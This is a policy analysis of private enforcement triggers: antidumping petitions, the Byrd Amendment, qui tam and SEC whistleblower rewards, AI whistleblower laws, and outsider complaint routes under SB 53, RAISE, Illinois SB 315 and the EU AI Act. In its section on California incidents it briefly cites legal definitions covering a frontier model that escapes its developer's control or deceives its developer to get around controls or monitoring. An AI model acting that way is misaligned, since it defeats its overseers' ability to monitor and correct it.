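The high success rate also makes abuse hard to punish. Antitrust law protects antidumping petitions, like FDA petitions, unless they are shams, and few are likely to be baseless enough to count as one. In May 2022 a federal court relied on this protection to dismiss an importer's claim against American mattress makers that had sought duties. Prusa argued in earlier work that companies are more likely to file petitions to harass rivals because the law doesn't penalise frivolous cases.

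Other companies in the same industry may be a better check. In *Firm Connectivity and Trade Protection Under Global Value Chains*, Park (2024) found that many companies in American cases from 2010 to 2020 stayed silent on petitions meant to protect them, or opposed them. Companies with affiliates abroad were less likely to take part. The Trade Commission was more likely to reject a petition when more domestic companies opposed it. Park attributes this to opponents knowing the industry as well as the petitioners do and being able to supply facts the petitioners left out. Companies may also be more willing to oppose a petition that already looks weak.

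### Do petitions follow real injury?

The best argument for relying on competitors is that they notice injury before anyone else. American customs codes divide imports into more than 15,000 products, so officials could hardly watch them all, and a typical case concerns only about eight. A producer knows when a customer leaves and often what price the new supplier offered. The Commerce Department accepts records of lost sales, price lists and invoices as evidence for a petition.

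In *Import Dynamics and Demands for Protection*, Hillberry and McCalman tested whether anything unusual happens in the market before a petition. They tracked monthly American imports of each product for the two years before a filing, separating imports from the countries the petition would name from all others. They also compared each product with similar products that had no petition.

Before a petition, the named countries had usually gained a large and lasting advantage over other foreign suppliers, and their sales had grown. But they had gained a similar advantage in the comparison products, where no petition followed. The difference was that demand for the petitioned products had fallen. Total imports of those products fell by about 8 percent in the last six months before the filing. They also fell by about 8 percent over the full two years, while imports of the comparison products grew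 by 7 percent.

These results are evidence that companies don't file at random or simply whenever they want to annoy a rival, but they don't show that dumping caused the injury. An industry whose customers are buying less will suffer even if foreign companies price fairly, and if imports from particular countries happen to be growing at the same time, it has someone to file against. Competitors seem to be good at detecting that they are in trouble but less reliable at identifying the cause.

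The same industries often file again. Craig Thomsen, an economist at the Trade Commission, calls these repeat cases "boomerang" filings, a term intended to be neutral. *U.S. Import Injury Boomerang Filings* (Thomsen 2023) examines industries that sought relief more than once between 1995 and 2020. There were 48, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and 19 of them made steel products. Most filed two or three times, but the makers of steel wire rod and of one kind of welded pipe each filed five times. The industries named an average of 7.6 countries each over the period.

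A count of repeat filings can't show whether the petitioners were abusing the law. An order covers only the countries named in the petition, and several studies have found that imports from other countries increase when duties begin, so an industry may need another petition to deal with the same problem. It may also file again because it has learned that petitions work and has already paid to learn the process. Researchers would need to compare the strength of first and later petitions to distinguish these explanations.

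### When the government paid petitioners

From 2000 the United States added a cash reward for supporting petitions. Under the Continued Dumping and Subsidy Offset Act, or Byrd Amendment, the customs service paid the duties it collected to companies that had supported the petition, instead of sending the money to the Treasury. In 2001 and 2002 more than 1,200 companies shared $561.1 million, in amounts from hundreds of dollars to over $60 million. *Byrd Boondoggle*, a critical account from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a GAO finding that five companies received nearly half of the money paid from 2001 to 2004.

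Reynolds (2006), in *Subsidizing rent-seeking*, argues that the law encouraged petitions in two ways. It increased what an industry could gain from a duty. It also gave each company a reason to join in instead of letting others pay for the case, because only supporters received money.

The numbers appear in a working version that the economist published under another surname (Olson 2004). *Subsidizing Rent-Seeking* covers petitions from 1980 to 2003. The yearly totals show no clear increase after the law passed. But after allowing for conditions such as unemployment, the value of imports and the use of factory capacity, Olson found that the law had raised the average number of petitions per industry by 34.9 percent. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model predicts the number of petitions companies would have filed without the reward, and the data include only three years of petitions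 under the new law.

There is less evidence that the law persuaded more companies to take part in each petition. The average share of an industry's companies that joined a petition rose from 40.4 to 46.3 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant once Olson controlled for other factors. A company could qualify for money by telling the government it supported someone else's petition, so it could still leave the legal costs to others.

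Some companies noticed the reward. The chief financial officer of a California mushroom processor said the company had not bothered to complain officially about foreign competition before, and that the money "absolutely" made it more likely to do so. In 2003, a group preparing a petition about shrimp distributed fliers telling producers they had to register to get a share of the duties.

These examples fit the prediction that a larger *W* brings in more filers, but they don't show whether the additional petitions were weaker. The mushroom processor might have had a good case that was too expensive to bring. The payments probably made the industry-support test less informative. Congress required broad support so that a petition would represent the industry, but when a company supports a petition in order to be paid, its support is weak evidence that imports have injured it.

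*The returns from rent-seeking* (2004) found that lawmakers were more likely to sponsor the law if they had received campaign contributions from potential beneficiaries of its payments. Trading partners objected that the United States was paying companies to complain, and in September 2002 the World Trade Organization ruled that the law violated international rules on subsidies. Congress repealed it in 2006, a decision Rus (2007) defends in *The Short Unhappy Life of the Byrd Amendment*. Companies could still claim duties on goods that had entered the country before October 2007, and the payments continued for years.

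## Do employees and paid informants make better triggers?

The Byrd Amendment paid companies that already had a commercial reason to complain. An employee who reports an employer usually has little to gain and a lot to lose. In the filing rule, *D* is close to zero because a pending investigation does not benefit the employee, and *c* can include the loss of a career. Two American programmes offer such people money to come forward.

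### Two ways to pay an informant

In a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf. The relator must have a lawyer and files the complaint under seal, which keeps it from the public and the company. The Justice Department then has at least 60 days to investigate, and courts often extend this period, sometimes for years. The department then either takes over the case or declines it. If it declines, the relator can continue alone.

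A company that loses may have to pay three times the amount of the false claims. The relator gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't (Leder-Luis 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*). The government can also have a suit dismissed against the relator's wishes. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can do this even if it first declined the case, as long as it joins later. Qui tam therefore already gives the government the power Engstrom discussed to block individual cases.

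The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays for tips but keeps control of the case. If a tip contains original information and leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the informant gets 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who saved SEC staff significant time but received nothing because the agency had collected no money. The SEC may also reduce an award if the informant took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. If the SEC ignores a good tip, the programme gives the informant no right to bring the case instead.

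### Who discovers fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed smaller companies and suits that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case. Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Employees often learn of a fraud through their normal work, without having to look for it as a regulator does.

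The study's best evidence on rewards comes from health care. The government pays many of the bills there, so an employee who discovers fraud is more likely to have a qui tam case. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds and 14 percent of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences between industries, but health-care workers may also see more evidence of fraud. The researchers found no effect from the whistleblower protections that Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, but their data covered only about two years under the new law.

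Estimates of how much fraud employees expose depend on which frauds a study counts and who gets the credit. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI employees, credits whistleblowers with exposing 40 percent of fraud in other industries. Dyck and colleagues credit the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, although the press called Enron executive Sherron Watkins the whistleblower.

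### How much fraud the suits prevented

Leder-Luis estimated how much whistleblower suits saved Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The study covers four practices that had each led to more than $100 million in settlements and could be identified in billing data. For each practice, Leder-Luis built a comparison from other types of spending, or other hospitals, that had followed a similar path before the first suit. The estimated saving is the gap between this comparison and actual spending over the five years after that suit.

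| Practice | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims for unusually expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Unnecessary hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |

The savings total $18.9 billion, from $1.9 billion in settlements, but nearly all of the savings come from the first row. Medicare pays hospitals extra for very expensive patients, and some hospitals had manipulated their cost reports to collect more. These payments were about $500 million a month when the first suit began in November 2002, and then fell by more than half. The estimate assumes they would otherwise have kept rising. If spending on all four practices had stayed level instead, the total saving would be $5.56 billion. Medicare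 also tightened its payment formula soon after the first suit, and might have done so without it.

Suits over the other three practices had a much smaller return, saving about $1.5 billion in total from about $1 billion in settlements. The suits studied were also among the largest successful ones, so a typical suit may have saved less. Even so, the benefits look large next to the public cost, which Leder-Luis puts at no more than $108.5 million for all health-care whistleblower suits in 2018.

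### Weak suits and repeated tips

Only 35.7 percent of the 3,269 health-care qui tam suits in the Justice Department data that Leder-Luis analysed recovered any money, and the median suit took 2.6 years. After 1995, the number of successful suits levelled off at about 75 a year while the total number of suits kept growing, so most of the additional suits seem to have failed. The filing rule would predict this if larger rewards made weaker cases worth bringing. But total settlements rose from $81 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, and some relators drop good cases because pursuing them costs too much.

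Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, while the government opened 401 investigations itself. The advocacy group TAF Coalition reports in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* that qui tam cases accounted for $5.34 billion of the year's recoveries, including $2.29 billion from cases the government had declined. Declined cases had brought in $69,500 in 1991, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. The government's refusal to take a case is therefore weak evidence that the case lacks merit.

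Some of the money from 2025 may never be paid, because about $2.8 billion of the total came from three verdicts that the defendants are appealing (Jones Day, *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* (Giampetruzzi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that relators received about $330 million. That is about 6 percent of qui tam recoveries, far below the 15 percent minimum that the law normally sets. The appeals may explain why the share is so low.

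The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips are so easy to send that sending one is weak evidence of the sender's confidence. But a bad tip does less damage at the SEC than a bad petition did at the FDA, because the SEC doesn't have to rule on each tip by a deadline, and a tip that its staff set aside places no burden on the company. The agency can also ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025.

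Potential informants can't count on a reward that depends on how much an agency enforces and collects. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). In fiscal year 2025, it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, as the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A few large cases can change the annual total, so these figures may not reflect a change in policy.

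LawAI, a legal think tank, considers the programme highly successful and reports that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* cautions that totals like this don't prove that a programme deters wrongdoing.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam

Opponents of qui tam argue that it lets private people exercise power that the Constitution gives to the president. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida struck down the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions in the *Zafirov* case, reasoning that the relator acted as a federal officer but had not been properly appointed. An appeals court rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). But the court told the judge to consider whether the law gives executive power to private people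 and whether it interferes with the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

The appeals court did not decide whether the government keeps enough control over relators, according to Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer*. The defendants had until 30 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). At least three justices have shown interest in the question. In *Polansky*, Justice Thomas wrote that qui tam had long been in "something of a constitutional twilight zone", and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

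Relators can still sue for now, but a federal AI law that relied on qui tam would face the same challenge. A programme like the SEC's avoids that challenge because the government brings every case. A state could also create its own qui tam law for AI, since these arguments concern the federal president's powers.

### What the law offers AI employees

An employee of an AI company can use these reward programmes only if a safety failure also involves cheating the government or breaking securities law, for example by misleading investors. Laws written specifically for AI protect employees who report safety problems but don't pay them for doing so.

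The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives its main protections to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

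Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a dangerous flaw may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but not those who report dangers that break no law.

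Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update whoever made a report monthly and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those the report accuses. SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate an employee's report. From 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. These summaries should provide the first official evidence of how employees use the law.

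Senator Chuck Grassley's federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more dangers. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Employees who won a retaliation case could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could exclude outside evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law. It might therefore not protect someone who reports a breach of SB 53.

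The bill had not moved beyond a Senate committee by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill on frontier AI from Representative Obernolte's office, also includes protection against retaliation. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

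### Would a reward be large enough?

Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would pay informants a share of the penalties resulting from their reports. They suggest a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the penalties are high enough to make up for what AI employees risk. Others have proposed rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

A share of the penalties under SB 53 would probably be too small. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would pay an informant at most $300,000. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but an informant in the same position could lose more than the maximum penalty for one violation. California could raise the penalties or pay rewards from public funds,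 as Polinsky's work on very large harms suggests.

Money may matter less to some employees. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 cases and a financial motive in eight, although only four of the whistleblowers had used a process that could have paid them. In at least 12 cases, doubts that anyone would act on the report discouraged the whistleblower. A regulator that investigates promptly might therefore bring in some reports that a larger reward would not.

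### What insiders can and can't tell a regulator

Insiders can't always tell whether something they have seen, such as a failed test, is a violation. A hospital clerk may know that a patient didn't need to stay overnight, but two AI researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about how dangerous the model is. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning about existential risk from AI. Such a broad warning may be correct, but on its own it doesn't give an enforcement agency a specific breach to investigate. Employees will be most useful where a developer has made a specific commitment that they can compare with what it did.

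Some of the people who know most are not employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that unpaid academics and other outside testers find many of the problems but depend on access that the developer can withdraw. The federal proposals would not protect these testers.

### Why employees may still stay silent

The whistleblowers we know about often faced retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees who revealed their names said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. Much of an AI employee's pay may be in private company shares, which they can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that taking back shares counts as retaliation, because courts might not read the current bills that way.

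Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for a covered employee to win. Once the employee shows that retaliation contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

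Secrecy agreements can discourage employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees may not know they are unenforceable. The SEC therefore penalises companies just for imposing agreements that stop people from reporting to it, and one company's penalty was $18 million. SB 53 similarly bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the federal bills because they only make such agreements unenforceable against someone who has already spoken up.

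Anonymity is hard to protect in a small workforce. Perhaps a dozen people know about a particular safety test, and the details that make a report convincing can also identify who wrote it. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which also makes it socially harder to report a colleague. Four whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, and two later lost it. A regulator could reduce the risk by requesting all of a developer's recent test results instead of only the one the informant described.

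## What can outsiders trigger under the AI laws now in force?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models, and all four let outsiders send in reports or complaints. Members of the public don't usually need the legal protection that an AI company's employees may have when they report a danger, but they do need an agency that will act on what they send.

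California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the amended version by late March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers' duties to publish a safety framework and pay for audits begin in 2028.

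The state laws share most of their wording. Each covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its main penalties for "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act is much broader and provides several ways to file complaints.

| Law | Who may file | With whom | What the agency must do | Who alone can seek the main penalties |
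|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Anyone | Office of Emergency Services | Review developers' reports; it may review the public's | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Anyone | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Anyone | The state's emergency management agency | Same, but the Attorney General also reviews | Attorney General |
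| EU AI Act, general complaint | Any person or organisation | National market surveillance authority | Take the complaint into account | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, complaint about a general-purpose model | Downstream providers | AI Office | No set response | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, qualified alert | The scientific panel | AI Office | No set response; it may investigate | European Commission |
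| EU AI Act, whistleblower report | People who learn of a breach through work | National authorities or the AI Office | National authorities must follow up and give feedback, normally within three months | National authorities or the Commission |

### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 invites the public to report critical safety incidents and nothing else. The California Legislature defined these as four kinds of event:

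- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

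The first three kinds require actual harm. If a security researcher finds a developer's stolen model weights for sale online, but the theft has not yet injured anyone, the developer doesn't have to report it as a critical safety incident. The fourth kind requires no injury, but the evidence would usually be in the developer's own logs, which outsiders can't see.

Most of the harm people blame on AI also falls outside the definition. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* lists bad medical advice, insurers that use algorithms to deny claims, and software that selects workers for dismissal. None of these would normally count under the Illinois law, which uses the same four categories.

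The public and developers report incidents through the same online portal. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the portal as confidential for both. A report must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, which an outsider may well not know.

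### What happens to a public report

The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit and "may review" those from the public. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, because developers will probably send few reports and they know what happened. The public could send thousands, as the SEC's experience with tips suggests, and a duty to review every one would let a few persistent filers take up the staff's time.

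But a public report is most valuable when the developer hasn't already told the state about the incident. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a developer that knows about an incident and stays silent is violating the law. An office that reads only developers' reports would have trouble noticing that one is missing.

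Even if the office reads a report from the public, it can't take the developer to court. It may pass the report to other state agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives the outsider no way to challenge officials who refuse to read the report, pass it on or bring a case.

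The outsider may never find out what happened, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature exempted them because they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year, but only for incidents it has reviewed, so it can leave out a report from a member of the public that nobody has read.

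Weak or dishonest reports can do little damage under this system. Filing one does not delay a model's release, so *D*, the filer's gain from a pending case, is close to zero unless the filer also publicises the accusation. California has avoided the FDA's problem with drug companies' petitions, but only by giving outsiders almost no power.

### Broken promises have no portal

Under SB 53, large developers can owe penalties for failing to report incidents, failing to follow their own safety frameworks, or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with those frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

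These violations are easier for outsiders to spot than most incidents. Large developers must publish their frameworks, and when they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. An advocacy group can compare these summaries with the framework, much as environmental groups compare a factory's discharge reports with its permit.

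The comparison will be harder than with a discharge permit, which contains a number that a regulator set. A developer writes its own framework and may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A group that does find a broken promise can't report it as a critical safety incident. It can write to the Attorney General, as anyone can about any state law, or to the developer, which must publish a way to contact it. SB 53 doesn't require either to reply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But publication helps enforcement only if somebody reads the documents and can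 get an official to act on what they find.

SB 53 also leaves a gap for smaller frontier developers. It requires them to report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers.

### What New York and Illinois add

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law after California and New York passed similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. New York and Illinois copied California's distinction between reports that officials must review and reports they may review. They gave developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident, and raised the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

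Illinois makes it easier for a report to reach a prosecutor. Its law requires developers to send incident reports to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency, and both must review them. In New York, the office that receives reports only has to consider passing them to the Attorney General.

New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which could pay for staff to read public reports. Each state will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so an outsider could prove in minutes that a developer has not. The agencies can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day without going through the Attorney General, though that is a small sum for such a company.

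The largest addition is Illinois's yearly audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and must describe any significant departure from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the agency and the Attorney General.

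This gives outsiders who can't inspect a company's records something firmer than a suspicion to cite. However, the developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report, and officials who ask for it are also entitled only to a redacted version. The law doesn't require the auditor to report a serious breach directly to the Attorney General.

From January 2027, an outsider whose report California ignores can send it to the other two states if the model also operates there, which gives some protection against one inattentive or captured office. Cities can't add their own routes. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, and SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

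### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. This is a stronger guarantee than California offers, but the article imposes no duty to investigate and sets no deadline.

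This route suits complaints about particular systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers, so a complaint from the public about a frontier model could reach the AI Office indirectly.

Downstream providers can complain directly to the AI Office under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, but they must identify a contact at the company they accuse, describe the facts, say which rule they think it broke, and explain why they think so. The Act doesn't specify what the AI Office must do with the complaint or by when.

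The Act defines a downstream provider broadly enough to include a company that builds a product on its own model, and Article 89 doesn't require complainants to be customers of the company they accuse. Read literally, these provisions would let one frontier developer file a complaint against another. A complaint doesn't take the target's model off the market, so a rival would gain much less than a drug company gained by delaying a generic. But the investigation would still have some effect on the target if the Commission demanded documents or tested the model.

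The scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office, can send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information, test the model, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Panel members must be independent of AI companies, so an alert should be more credible than a competitor's complaint. The Commission can still decline to act on an alert.

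Whistleblowers get the firmest promise of a response. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees. This is a much wider group than SB 53's "covered employees". National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The AI Office has had its own confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

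Most of these provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

Some complaints will concern duties that do not yet apply. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. People could still file complaints during a postponement, but there would be fewer breaches to complain about.

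The AI Act has no private right of action, but it lets consumer organisations enforce it under the EU's directive on representative actions. An organisation approved by a member state can ask a court to stop a breach that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. This is the closest European equivalent to a citizen suit, although it is easier to imagine such a case over a misleading consumer chatbot than over a secret training run.

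### Should private people be able to sue?

The New York and Illinois laws state that they create no private right of action. California's SB 53 has no such general statement, and it expressly leaves existing legal remedies in place. However, only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties, and the only private suit it provides for is a retaliation claim by a covered employee.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen urge every state to explicitly rule out private enforcement, because courts sometimes find an implied right to sue in laws that do not mention one. They wrote the paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. Goldberg also manages the Washington office of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies.

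Goldberg and Hansen object to suits in which nobody needs to show harm. They don't object to suits by people whom AI has injured, which they think existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already allow. When an AI system makes a mistake, the fault may lie with the developer, the company that deployed it or the user. A government investigator can find out who is at fault before deciding whether to penalise anyone, and can give a company that acted in good faith a chance to fix the problem. California's Attorney General reported that 75 percent of the companies the office notified under the state's privacy law came into compliance. Goldberg and Hansen argue that private lawyers sue first and look for a settlement.

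Their main example is Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints, which lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. There were 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after, and more than 200 the year after that. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion because 9,500 employees had scanned their fingerprints at work without adequate disclosures.

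Goldberg and Hansen also cite a finding that plaintiffs in these cases received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. That comparison is misleading because it sets one person's payment against the fee for a whole case, which may have involved thousands of people. The rise in suits is more persuasive, though it doesn't show how many of the sued companies had obeyed the law, or how many others began to obey it for fear of a suit.

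These examples are strong evidence against paying plaintiffs a fixed sum for every violation. In the filing rule, such payments make *W* very large even when the violation did no damage. The examples are weaker evidence against suits that award the plaintiff nothing, such as those under the Clean Water Act, although the California settlements show that those suits can lead to payments too.

An injury requirement also fits frontier AI badly, because SB 53 exists mainly to prevent disasters. If only injured people can sue, no private suit can enforce a safety framework until the framework has failed.

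Goldberg and Hansen observed that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed. California has since enacted one. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets people injured by a violation sue for an injunction and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Because it requires an injury, the law is closer to Goldberg and Hansen's position than to a citizen suit.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a template for state legislation. The bill would make it easier for injured people to win lawsuits by classifying a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so that courts could apply the same law they use for a faulty car. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

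The injured person would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped it in time, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and how well the developer had tested the model before release. The developer would have to keep its test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If the developer could not produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

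Under the bill, any company whose actions helped cause the harm could have to pay the full amount and then recover shares from the others. The bill would void contracts that require customers to cover a developer's liability. The institute argues that developers now use such contracts to shift the risk to companies that have little ability to test the model. A developer could escape liability if someone else had changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, but it would have to prove that the change caused the harm.

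Such a law would enforce safety practices indirectly, because a developer that skipped its tests would be easier to sue after an accident. But nobody could use the law to challenge a skipped test until an accident had happened. It would also be least effective at deterring the largest disasters, because a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept suits by injured people, but they differ over how much new law those people need. Neither proposes letting uninjured people sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework.

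### What Congress might override

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Developers could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements, far more than under the state laws.

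The draft would also create federal rules on incident reporting and a role for independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Outsiders might still be able to report through the state portals, because a portal for public reports does not obviously regulate the development of a model. But if the states' own safety rules no longer applied, state officials could act on those reports only under the federal standards.

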